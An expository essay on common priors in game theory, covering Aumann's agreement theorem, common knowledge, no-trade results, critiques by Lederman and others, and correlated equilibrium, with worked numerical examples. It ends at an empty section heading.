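# Common Priors in Game Theory: Aumann's Agreement Theorem, Correlated Equilibrium and Their Critics

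## What are priors, information partitions and common knowledge?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In most of its economic uses, these people know different things. The seller of a car knows about faults that the buyer doesn't, and a bidder at an auction knows what a painting is worth to her but must guess what it is worth to the other bidders. To work out what people will do, a theorist has to specify what each of them believes, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. Theorists usually assume that everyone starts with the same probability distribution over all the possibilities, and that each person then learns something different. The shared starting distribution is called a common prior.

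Robert Aumann, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used this starting point to prove two well-known theorems. His 1976 agreement theorem shows that if people share a prior and their opinions on some question are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on), those opinions must be the same. His 1987 theorem, in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, derives correlated equilibrium, a generalization of Nash equilibrium, from rational choice. In the same paper he observed that most economic work on unequal information, from auctions and bargaining to insurance and bankruptcy, assumes common priors, openly or tacitly. Economists including Stephen Morris and Faruk Gul have disputed whether people ought to share a prior. The theorems and the objections rely on the same mathematics, which an example with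 four boxes can illustrate.

### States, priors and posteriors

Someone hides a ball in one of four boxes, numbered 1 to 4, and each box is equally likely. Ann learns whether the ball is in one of boxes 1 and 2 or one of boxes 3 and 4. Bob looks only in box 4. Each knows what the other could find out, but not what the other found.

A *state of the world* is a complete description of everything the players may be uncertain about. This example has four states, one for each box. An *event* is a set of states, so "the ball is on the left" is the event {1, 2}. A player's *prior* is the probability the player assigns to each state before receiving any private information. Ann and Bob have the same prior, 1/4 for each box.

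A player's *information partition* divides the states into cells so that each state is in exactly one cell. The player knows which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states within it. Ann's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}. Bob's is {1, 2, 3}, {4}, because if he finds box 4 empty, he cannot tell the other three apart.

A player's *posterior* is what remains of the prior after conditioning on the cell. If p is the prior, E an event and P the player's cell, the posterior probability of E is

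p(E | P) = p(E and P) / p(P),

which makes sense only if the cell has a positive prior probability. Take the event that the ball is in box 1, and suppose that it is in fact there. Ann's cell is {1, 2}, with prior probability 1/2, so her posterior is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. Bob's cell is {1, 2, 3}, with prior probability 3/4, so his is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. The other states work the same way:

| True state | Ann's cell | Ann's probability for box 1 | Bob's cell | Bob's probability for box 1 |
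|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 2 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 3 | {3, 4} | 0 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 4 | {3, 4} | 0 | {4} | 0 |

Players with a common prior can therefore hold different current beliefs. Ann and Bob started with the same prior and updated it correctly, but their posteriors differ. Their posteriors are still linked, because each player's posteriors average to the common prior when each cell is weighted by its prior probability. For Ann, 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4, and for Bob, 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/4.

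A common prior also does not guarantee accurate beliefs. *Agreeing to Disagree*, Bonanno and Nehring's (1997) survey of the literature on Aumann's theorem, describes two scientists who agree on the relative likelihood of seven possible laws of nature, and who therefore agree that a certain proposition has probability 24/32, or 75%. After they run different experiments, the first scientist assigns the proposition a probability of 12/14 (about 86%) and the second 15/21 (about 71%). The proposition is false in this example, so the first scientist has moved away from the truth by reasoning correctly from sound evidence.

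The table also lets us work out what each player believes about the other's beliefs. If the ball is in box 1, Ann knows that Bob's probability is 1/3, since it is 1/3 at both states in her cell. Bob considers three states possible. Ann's probability is 1/2 at two of them and 0 at the third, so he thinks it 2/3 likely that her probability is 1/2. These second-order beliefs follow from the prior and the partitions, so they don't have to be added to the model. In a game, the states also have to record what each player does, because Bob is also uncertain about Ann's choice. Aumann argued that this does not deny Ann's freedom to choose, because the model describes the game from the standpoint of an outside observer, who cannot tell in advance what the players will want to do.

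### Common knowledge

A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that she alone knows. When one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, that they know she knows, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in *Convention* (1969), and Aumann defined it independently.

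The same gap appears in the box example. Suppose again that the ball is in box 1, and consider the fact that it is not in box 4. Bob knows this because he has looked there, and Ann knows it because she knows that the ball is on the left. Ann also knows that Bob knows. But Bob does not know that Ann knows, so the fact is not common knowledge. For all he can tell, the ball is in box 3, and in that case Ann would know only that it was in box 3 or 4.

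A player *knows* an event at a given state if the event contains the player's whole cell at that state. An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, replaced this infinite list of conditions with a single one. The *meet* of Ann's and Bob's partitions is their finest common coarsening, which is the finest partition whose every cell is both a union of Ann's cells and a union of Bob's. An event is common knowledge at a state if it contains the cell of the meet in which that state lies.

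We can find the cell by following overlaps from state 1, where Ann's cell is {1, 2}. Bob's cell containing those states is {1, 2, 3}, which adds state 3. Ann's cell at 3 is {3, 4}, which adds state 4, and no states remain. The meet therefore has the single cell {1, 2, 3, 4}, so the only event that is ever common knowledge between Ann and Bob is the trivial one that the ball is in some box.

Now suppose somebody opens box 4 in front of them both and it is empty. Ann and Bob could each already rule out box 4, so her probability for box 1 stays at 1/2 and his at 1/3. But the opening splits Ann's cell {3, 4}, so her partition is now {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, while Bob's is still {1, 2, 3}, {4}. Chaining from state 1 now reaches only states 1, 2 and 3. The meet has split into {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and it is now common knowledge that the ball is not in box 4.

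The single condition and the infinite list are equivalent. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Because M is made up of whole cells of every player, each player's cell at any state in M lies inside M, so every player knows M at every state in M. Each player therefore also knows that every player knows M, and the same step repeats at every further level. Any event that contains M is therefore common knowledge. For the other direction, Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2013), in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, use the chain. If some state in M lies outside the event E, a series of overlapping cells leads from the true state to that one, and each cell contains the states that one player cannot exclude. Ann cannot exclude that Bob cannot exclude (and so on, for each step in the chain) that E is false. One item on the infinite list therefore fails, and E is not common knowledge.

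This model idealises the players a good deal. A player's cell always contains the true state, so she is never certain of anything false, and whenever she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it.

### The common prior assumption

Nothing so far required Ann and Bob to start from the same numbers. Write Ω for the set of all states and p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the priors of n players over Ω. The *common prior assumption* (CPA) is the condition that there is one probability distribution p on Ω such that

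p₁ = p₂ = … = pₙ = p.

To see what the condition excludes, suppose Bob suspects that whoever hid the ball favors box 1. His prior gives 7/10 to that box and 1/10 to each of the others. When he finds box 4 empty, his probability for box 1 rises to (7/10)/(9/10) = 7/9. Ann's is 1/2, but she and Bob have different information, which could explain the disagreement. Suppose instead that Bob learns what Ann learned, that the ball is on the left. His probability for box 1 is then (7/10)/(8/10) = 7/8, while Ann's is still 1/2. This cannot happen under the CPA, because players in the same cell have the same posterior, and any difference between players' posteriors comes from a difference in what they have learned.

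The suspicious Bob breaks no law of probability, and his beliefs are also consistent with the best-known theory of where a person's probabilities come from. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, inferred probabilities from choices. Suppose a man has two eggs, one brown and one white, and we offer him a dollar if he picks one that turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one. Savage proposed axioms for preferences among acts, for instance that they must form a consistent ranking, and that a comparison between two acts must not depend on circumstances in which both have the same result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, exactly one probability function represents that person's beliefs. But each axiom applies to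 one person's preferences at a time, so none requires Ann and Bob to have the same probabilities. Savage accepted this. He acknowledged the appeal of the idea that two reasonable people with the same tastes and the same information would act alike, but thought that it did not correspond "even roughly with reality", though he admitted that he had no strong argument for his pessimism.

A common prior therefore needs its own argument. Aumann called the CPA the only element of his 1987 model that did not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach, which treats all uncertainty as a matter of personal probabilities. He defended it with the Harsanyi doctrine, named after the economist John Harsanyi, which holds that rational people's probabilities should differ only where their information does. Aumann used the two names interchangeably, but the CPA is a formal condition on a model and the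 doctrine is a claim about rationality, so one can be accepted without the other.

The formal condition is also somewhat stronger than it looks. Aumann took the players' partitions and priors to be common knowledge in the everyday sense, and he thought this was true by definition. If Ann were unsure whether Bob had looked into box 4, then "the ball is in box 1" would be an incomplete description, and it would have to be split into a state in which Bob had looked and a state in which he had not. Once the states are complete, no doubt about the partitions remains. Aumann argued the same way about priors. But splitting the states ensures only that each player has a definite prior in each state. A player's prior might still vary from one state to another, unless we assume, as Aumann did, that each player has a single prior over all of them. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*,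 the philosopher Lederman builds models in which it does vary. He points out that the usual motivation for the CPA is that rational people with the same evidence have the same beliefs. This supports the conclusion that they share a prior, but not that they know which prior they share, and the standard model includes both assumptions.

### Models with and without a prior stage

In the example of the boxes, there was a moment before anyone looked when Ann and Bob had the same information and could have told a bystander their probabilities. That moment is the *prior stage*. The two scientists were also at a prior stage before they ran their experiments. In such cases the prior is an ordinary set of beliefs that people held at a certain time, and the CPA is a claim about those beliefs that could be true or false.

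Two historians disagree about whether a letter is a forgery. Each has a probability that it is, an opinion about the other's probability, an opinion about the other's opinion of her own probability, and so on up an endless belief hierarchy. They never had the same information, and they never agreed on what each might later learn. A theorist can still construct a set of states, with beliefs assigned at each, so that the true state reproduces the historians' present beliefs at every level. But most of these states only represent what one historian thinks the other may be thinking. If the model has a common prior, the historians' present beliefs could have come from it by conditioning, though nobody ever held it. Bonanno and Nehring call the CPA, when applied to cases like this, "a mathematical property whose conceptual content is not clear".

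The mathematics is the same for the boxes and for the historians, and Aumann's theorems apply wherever their formal conditions are met. Each theorem assumes that the players have a common prior and meet certain other conditions. It follows in one that their openly held opinions coincide, and in the other that their actions form a correlated equilibrium. Such a theorem can give us a reason to accept its premise, if we have reason to believe the conclusion and no better explanation for it. It can give us a reason to reject the premise, if the conclusion is plainly false of reasonable people. Or it can do neither. We have to settle whether Aumann's theorems give anyone a reason to accept a common prior, or only show what follows from having one.

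## What does the agreement theorem prove, and does it support a common prior?

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have different information and neither knows what the other learned. In Aumann's phrase, people with the same priors cannot agree to disagree. He published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought it mathematically trivial given the right framework.

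### The proof

Let A be the event, p the common prior, and M the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for A is q₁ and that Bob's is q₂.

1. M consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, P₁, P₂, …, Pₖ, which do not overlap. Because her posterior is common knowledge, it is q₁ at every state in M. So for each of these cells, p(A and Pⱼ) / p(Pⱼ) = q₁.
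2. Multiplying by the probability of the cell gives p(A and Pⱼ) = q₁ × p(Pⱼ).
3. Now add up these equations for all of Ann's cells in M. The left sides sum to p(A and M) and the right sides to q₁ × p(M), so q₁ = p(A | M).
4. M also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, so the same steps give q₂ = p(A | M). Therefore q₁ = q₂.

The philosopher John Collins, in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, pictures the states as a field. Red fences divide it into one person's cells, blue fences divide it into the other's, and M is a plot with both a red and a blue fence along its entire boundary. If the red person's posterior is 1/2 on every red-fenced piece of the plot, then it is 1/2 for the whole plot. Likewise, if the blue person's posterior is the same on every blue-fenced piece, then it is also her posterior for the whole plot. With a common prior, both people have the same posterior for the whole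 plot, so hers must be 1/2 too.

The proof uses the common prior only in the last step. If Ann's prior is p₁ and Bob's is p₂, the argument still gives q₁ = p₁(A | M) and q₂ = p₂(A | M). Neither expression involves anyone's private information. So if two people's posteriors are common knowledge and differ, their priors conditional on what is common knowledge must differ too. In the last section's example, the suspicious Bob gives box 1 a probability of 7/10 before anyone has looked, while Ann gives it 1/4. They can tell each other these probabilities and keep disagreeing indefinitely, because neither has any private information for the other to infer.

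### Knowing each other's posteriors

The theorem would be false if it assumed only that the two people know each other's posteriors. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Ann's partition is {a, b}, {c, d} and Bob's is {a, b, c}, {d}, as in the example of the boxes but with letters for numbers. The event is now {a, d}, that the ball is in one of the two end boxes, and the true state is a.

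Ann's posterior is 1/2, since one of the two states in her cell is in the event. Bob's is 1/3. Ann knows Bob's posterior because it is 1/3 at both a and b, and Bob knows Ann's because it is 1/2 in both of her cells. So each knows the other's posterior, and the two posteriors differ. But Bob cannot rule out c, and at c Ann could not rule out d, where Bob would have found the ball and his posterior would be 1. Bob therefore does not know that Ann knows his posterior, so his posterior is not common knowledge.

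Suppose they now announce their posteriors in turn, honestly, with Ann going first.

| Announcement | What the listener can infer | State of play |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say this at any state | Ann 1/2, Bob 1/3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | The state is not d. Ann knew this, but it is now common knowledge | Ann 1/2, Bob 1/3 |
| Ann: 1/2 | The state is not c, since at c she would now say 0 | Ann 1/2, Bob 1/2 |
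| Bob: 1/2 | Nothing new | Both at 1/2 |

Ann says the same thing twice, but Bob learns something only the second time, because by then she would have said something different at c.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that this always happens when the two people share a prior and have finitely many cells. Each announcement either splits one of the listener's cells or reveals nothing. Only finitely many splits are possible, so eventually announcements reveal nothing more. The posteriors are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. The two scientists in the last section, for example, had posteriors of 12/14 and 15/21 after their experiments. In Bonanno and Nehring's account, the first exchange moves them to 7/9 and 15/17, and the next brings both to 7/9.

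Reaching agreement can take many rounds. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree. Aumann gives a more natural example of delay. Two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and the other tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they announce these, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. But suppose each tossed the coin four times, and one got three heads and the other three tails. Their posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3, but if neither knows how many tosses the other had, neither can tell how much evidence the other's posterior is based on. Each has to infer this using a prior over the number of tosses, and they may need several rounds to agree.

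They also don't always reach the posterior they would have reached by sharing their evidence. *Review: We Can't Disagree Forever*, a forum post on the 1982 paper, gives a simple case. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that they rolled the same number. Each says 1/6 whatever the roll, so they agree at once and learn nothing. If they had told each other their rolls, they would have known whether the numbers matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. If the dice are very slightly unfair, so that each face has a different probability, Alice's posterior reveals her roll.

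### Is disagreement evidence against a common prior?

The theorem cannot prove that people have a common prior, because it assumes one. Agreement does little to confirm a common prior either, because people with different priors often agree. If somebody opens box 1 in front of Ann and the suspicious Bob, and the ball is there, both will be certain of it. A much stronger condition, that no agreeable bet exists, does imply a common prior in finite models, but that is a separate result. The agreement theorem can more easily count against a common prior than for it. People who share a prior and meet the theorem's other conditions cannot openly disagree, so people who do openly disagree either have different priors or fail one of the other conditions.

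Aumann remarked in the 1976 paper that his result "might be considered evidence against" the Harsanyi doctrine, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily about probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, suggested that this may be the most compelling argument against the assumption. His argument is that a common prior would make public disagreement impossible, yet apparently rational people often disagree publicly. Lederman gives the examples of scientists who have debated each other in print for decades and jurors who still differ about a defendant's guilt at the end of a long trial.

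Aumann also thought the theorem gave some support to equal priors. Researchers had already developed methods for reconciling experts' probabilities, such as the Delphi technique. He thought these made sense if the experts were implicitly exchanging information, but not if they simply had different "innate" priors. This is weak support, however, because experts with different priors can also learn from each other's evidence, and their probabilities often move closer together as they do.

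One way to resist the argument from disagreement is to deny that the posteriors are common knowledge, since the two people may only be partway through the exchange. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that for any finite sequence of alternating opinions, there is a common prior and a pair of partitions under which two perfectly rational people would produce exactly that sequence. The only restriction is that if one person announces a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. For example, one may repeatedly say 3/4 and the other 1/4 before both settle on 3/4. The transcript of a finite argument that meets this restriction therefore never contradicts a common prior by itself.

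That doesn't make the common prior a good explanation of the transcript. In their construction, the speakers can keep repeating themselves because each repetition rules out states in which the speaker would by now have been certain. For this to describe two historians who have argued about a letter for twenty years, the latest restatement of an old opinion would still have to give the other historian new information. Sometimes it may, but this seems unlikely in most long disagreements, where each party could have predicted years ago what the other would say today.

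Aumann himself replied that people may respect each other's judgment and still think others make mistakes in forming their posteriors. He meant systematic biases of the kind the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described, not slips in arithmetic. Tversky had also suggested to him that people may disregard information they find unpleasant.

Lederman gives an example in which the mere possibility of error lets two people agree to disagree. Arnheim and Diotima consider six states equally likely. Arnheim's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and Diotima's are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Diotima conditions correctly in states 1 and 2, but in the other states she would mistakenly give probability 1/2 to state 6 and 1/6 to each of 3, 4 and 5. For the event {1, 6}, Arnheim's posterior is 1/3 and Diotima's is 1/2 in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge. If the true state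 is 1, neither has made a mistake, but they still agree to disagree, because Arnheim cannot rule out state 3, where Diotima would have made one.

Some errors do not help Aumann, though. Bonanno and Nehring report that the game theorist Dov Samet extended the theorem to people who can fail to notice that they don't know something. One example is a man who takes in good news and ignores bad news. After good news he knows that things are going well, and after bad news he still considers possible everything he did before. He never rules out the truth, and whatever he knows, he knows that he knows, so Samet's result applies to him. With a common prior, he and a perfectly rational partner still cannot agree to disagree. Tversky's suggestion, in this simple form, would therefore not explain open disagreement. Geanakoplos (2021), who thinks most economic actors are more like Dr. Watson than like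 Sherlock Holmes, found even weaker conditions under which people cannot agree to disagree.

Aumann's reply also creates a problem for the rest of his program. His 1987 theorem on correlated equilibrium assumes that players are Bayes rational in every state, so their rationality is common knowledge. If people disagree because they suspect each other of bias, they can still have a common prior, but it cannot be common knowledge that everyone handles information correctly. Most models in game theory also assume this common knowledge.

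### Speculative trade

The averaging argument in the proof also applies to bets. Suppose Bob will pay Ann an amount that depends on the state, with a negative amount meaning that she pays him. If it is common knowledge that Ann expects to gain, the expected payment is positive in each of her cells in M, so under p it is positive over the whole of M. If it is also common knowledge that Bob expects to gain, the same argument applied to his cells shows that the expected payment over M is negative. Both cannot be true, so with a common prior there is no agreeable bet.

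Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied this reasoning to markets. In one of their examples, two traders can bet a dollar on an event. Trader 1 wins if it happens and trader 2 wins if it does not. Both have the same prior over the event and a signal with five possible values:

| Signal | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
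| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Trader 1's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, and trader 2's are {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. Suppose the signal is 3. Trader 1 then gives the event a probability of 0.20/0.30 = 2/3, and trader 2 gives it 0.10/0.30 = 1/3. If each considers only these numbers, both will want to bet.

But each should consider what the other's willingness to bet implies. If the signal were 1, trader 2 would know it and refuse, because the event would then have a probability of 0.8. So if trader 1 sees {1, 2}, the bet can go ahead only when the signal is 2, where the event has a probability of 1/4, and he should refuse. Likewise, trader 1 refuses when the signal is 5, so if trader 2 sees {4, 5}, the bet can go ahead only at 4, where the event has a probability of 3/4, and trader 2 should refuse as well. Both accept only when the signal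 is 3, where the odds are even. Neither trader then expects to gain, and if they dislike risk even slightly, neither will bet.

Their general theorem concerns traders who are at least weakly risk-averse and have already reached an allocation that is Pareto-optimal by their prior beliefs, meaning that no further trade could make one of them better off without making another worse off. The traders then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that a trade is feasible and that everybody is willing to make it, then everybody must be indifferent to it, and strictly risk-averse traders will not trade at all. Otherwise the traders could have agreed beforehand to make the trade whenever this situation arose, and their original allocation would not have been optimal. Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke about refusing to join any club that would have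 him as a member.

But in real markets, traders buy and sell shares and currencies all day, and many seem to be betting that they know better than the person on the other side. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* points out that explaining speculation as trade on private information conflicts with the no-trade theorems. If traders had a common prior and the theorems' other assumptions held, this speculation would not occur, so the volume of speculative trade may seem to refute the common prior.

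The theorem's many other premises weaken this inference. People also trade to insure themselves or because they need cash, and the volume of trading doesn't show how much of it is speculation. The traders' willingness to trade may also not be common knowledge. Nor did Milgrom and Stokey assume a common prior. They required only that traders' beliefs be *concordant*, which means roughly that the traders agree about how to interpret the information. Two grain traders may assign different probabilities to a good harvest, so long as they agree on how likely each crop report would be given a good harvest and given a bad one. Their different opinions would lead them to trade once, at the start, and a crop report would give them no reason to trade again.

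So different opinions about the harvest cannot by themselves explain why people keep trading as news comes in. If different priors are the explanation, traders must disagree about what the news means. Such disagreement would contradict a common prior, since people who share a prior have concordant beliefs. But anyone who takes speculation as evidence for different priors should be able to say why traders would disagree in this particular way.

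### Must the players know which prior they share?

In the arguments so far, the suspect has usually been the common prior, the common knowledge of posteriors, or somebody's reasoning. Lederman argues that Aumann's proof needs more than these. In his analysis, the proof uses four assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out:

1. There is some particular prior such that the people commonly know that they share it.
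2. They commonly know that each of them updates by conditioning.
3. They commonly know that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it.
4. They commonly know that each of them updates only on truths.

In the example of Arnheim and Diotima, it is not common knowledge that both update by conditioning. For each of the other assumptions, Lederman also gives an example in which people with the same prior openly disagree, although nobody has done anything wrong in the actual state.

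False beliefs are perhaps the easiest case to imagine. Collins gives an example with three equally likely states, u, v and w. One person never learns anything, and gives w a probability of 1/3. The other is always sure that the state is not w. In state u she is right, and each knows what the other thinks, but they disagree about w. The first person merely considers it possible that the second is mistaken. Collins concludes that the agreement theorem is correct but empty. To restore it for beliefs that could be false, we must require each person to have given a prior probability of zero to the states in which she would be wrong. These states differ from person to person, so he thinks the requirement is incompatible with equal priors.

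Lederman gives an example without the assumption that people who know something also know that they know it. Clarisse looks at a rectangle from a distance and cannot rule out any that differs from the true one by less than 0.6 centimeters in both height and width. The six possible rectangles, all equally likely, measure 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 and 11.5 × 11. The first two and last two count as extreme. Whichever rectangle she sees, exactly half of those she cannot rule out are extreme, so she always gives an extreme rectangle a probability of 1/2. Walter, who sees nothing, gives it 4/6. They both know all this in advance and still disagree. If the rectangle is 10 × 10, Clarisse knows that it isn't 11 × 10.5, but she doesn't know that she knows this, because for all she can tell it is 10.5 × 10.5, in which case she could not rule out 11 × 10.5. Lederman then adds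 two outcomes in which a card narrows down the possibilities for her. If one of these occurs, Clarisse does know what she knows, and she and Walter still disagree, at 1/2 and 5/8.

What people know about the prior matters most for the debate about common priors. Lederman's simpler example has six states and two people, Evens and Odds. Evens always has the uniform prior, and her cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Odds also has the uniform prior if the state is 1, 2 or 3. If it is 4, 5 or 6, he has a prior that gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to every other state. His cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. In every state, Evens gives probability 1/2 to the event that the state is an even number. Odds gives it 1/3 in {1, 2, 3}, and also in {4, 5, 6}, where the two even states have 2/9 out of a total of 6/9. If the true state is 1, they have the same prior, have updated correctly, and openly disagree.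 Odds knows that they share a prior, but he does not know that Evens knows it.

One might reply that rational people should at least know that they share a prior, if reason requires them to. Lederman therefore has another pair, Leo and Ulrich, who have the same prior as each other in every state, and commonly know this, but whose shared prior is different in different states. Call the two possible priors α and β. With the following weights, in twelfths, we get the posteriors in his example:

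| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior they both have | α | α | α | α | β | β | β |
| Weights under α | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weights under β | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Leo's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, and Ulrich's are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. Leo assigns the event {1, 3, 7} a posterior of 4/6 in both cells, conditioning α on the first and β on the second. Ulrich's posterior is 1/2 in {1, 2}. In his larger cell it is 5/10 whether he conditions α or β. So it is common knowledge that Leo's posterior is 2/3 and Ulrich's is 1/2.

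Such cases cannot arise if Aumann was right in 1987 that complete states leave no doubt about anyone's prior. He added that this claim has no formal content, because people in the model know events, and a prior is not an event. Each player uses only her own prior to reach a decision, so whether she "knows" anyone else's does not affect the conclusions. Hanson (2006) represented doubts about priors by embedding the standard model in a larger one, in which people have beliefs about where their priors came from. But the larger model has its own prior, which its players cannot be uncertain about.

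Aumann's argument is sound for his own model, which has a single prior p over all the states, so Leo and Ulrich's situation does not arise. But the Harsanyi doctrine requires only that Leo and Ulrich share a prior in each state, not that they know which one, so the prior may vary between states. Lederman suggests two reasons they might not know. Which prior is rational may depend on physical facts that neither of them knows. Or it may be possible to work out the rational prior by pure thought, but a rational person could still be unsure of it, as with an unproved mathematical conjecture.

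Lederman's solution requires a state in which somebody does not know his own prior, as Ulrich does not in states 3 to 7. If Leo and Ulrich shared a prior in every state and each always knew his own, the prior would be the same throughout each of Leo's cells and each of Ulrich's. Because overlapping cells connect all of M, the prior would then be the same throughout M, and Aumann's proof would go through. It is hard to believe that somebody does not know his own prior if a prior is an opinion he held before receiving private information, as Ann and Bob did before anyone looked into the boxes, since they could have told each other their opinions. It is much easier to believe if a prior is a standard for what the evidence supports, since people often follow a standard that they couldn't write down.

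Lederman therefore seems to be right about the Harsanyi doctrine. Long-standing open disagreement between careful people does not refute the claim that the same evidence justifies the same probabilities, because one can accept that claim without accepting that everyone knows which probabilities those are. Economists who use the CPA, however, work with models that have a single p and players who update on true information by conditioning. These models include all four of Lederman's assumptions, and open disagreement does count against the four taken together.

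## How does correlated equilibrium follow from rationality and a common prior?

The agreement theorem is about what people believe, while Aumann's 1987 theorem is about what they do when each person's best action depends on the actions of the others. Game theorists usually analyze such situations using *Nash equilibrium*, a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only his own. A strategy may be *mixed*, meaning the player picks his action at random with fixed probabilities, independently of the other players.

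Aumann found it puzzling that anyone should play a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game, each player has a reason to play their part only if they expect the other to do the same. Many games also have several equilibria, so each player would have to guess which one the other had in mind. The problem would disappear if the players knew each other's strategies, but Aumann thought this assumption too restrictive.

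Aumann also wanted to answer a criticism from Bayesians. On their view, a player should estimate how likely each of the other players' actions is, then choose the action that pays best on average, which doesn't seem to involve equilibrium. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey concluded in 1982 that Bayesian theory puts no limits on what players expect of each other, and that game theorists should turn to psychology to learn what those expectations are. Aumann replied that they had ignored the fact that a rational player has to consider how the other players are reasoning about him. Once he does, Aumann argued, the Bayesian view leads to correlated equilibrium rather than Nash equilibrium.

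### Correlated equilibrium

Ann and Bob are driving straight at each other in a game of chicken. Each can swerve or drive on. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the game's Nash equilibria, one player swerves and the other drives on. In the third, each swerves with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, swerving has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4⅔ and driving on has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 7 = 4⅔, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. They crash with probability 1/9.

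Suppose a mediator has three cards, marked "both swerve", "only Ann swerves" and "only Bob swerves". She draws one at random and privately tells each player only their own part. If Ann hears "swerve", the card is one of the first two, so Bob is equally likely to swerve or drive on. Her expected payoff is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 if she obeys and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 if she drives on. If Ann hears "drive on", she knows that Bob has heard "swerve", so she gets 7 if she obeys and 6 if she swerves. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so neither player can gain by disobeying as long as the other obeys.

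Each player's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, for a total of 10. They could not both get 5 by taking turns among the Nash equilibria, where their expected payoffs add up to only 9 or 9⅓.

The mediator's cards are a *correlated equilibrium*, which is a probability distribution over action profiles (lists of one action for each player) such that a player who hears only his own part cannot gain by departing from it while the others follow theirs. Let p(j, k) be the probability that Ann's part is j and Bob's is k, and let u(j, k) be Ann's payoff. The condition for Ann is that for every action j and every alternative q,

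Σₖ p(j, k) × [u(j, k) − u(q, k)] ≥ 0.

If we divide the inequality by the probability that Ann hears j, the weights become her posterior for Bob's actions. So the inequality means that when she hears j, she expects j to give her at least as high a payoff as q. Bob's condition is the same with the roles exchanged. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, writes the condition for any number of players, with k standing for a combination of everyone else's actions.

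For chicken, let a be the probability that both swerve, b that only Ann swerves, c that only Bob swerves, and d that they crash. If Ann hears "swerve", the inequality is a(6 − 7) + b(2 − 0) ≥ 0. Together with the other three, this gives

a ≤ 2b, a ≤ 2c, 2d ≤ b, 2d ≤ c.

Any probabilities that satisfy these four conditions are a correlated equilibrium. The best one that treats the players equally has a = 1/2 and b = c = 1/4, and gives each of them an expected payoff of 5.25. A bad one has b = c = 2/5 and d = 1/5, so the players crash one time in five and each expects only 3.6. Because the conditions are linear, correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, as Aumann pointed out.

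However, correlation does not make it rational for players to act against their own interests. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, he gets 0 and the other gets 6. They could average 3 each by tossing a coin to decide who cooperates alone. But the player chosen to cooperate would get 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting, so the coin toss is not a correlated equilibrium. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect.

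Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, in which Ann learns nothing about Bob's action from her own. Using a public coin toss to choose between two Nash equilibria also gives a correlated equilibrium.

### The theorem and its proof

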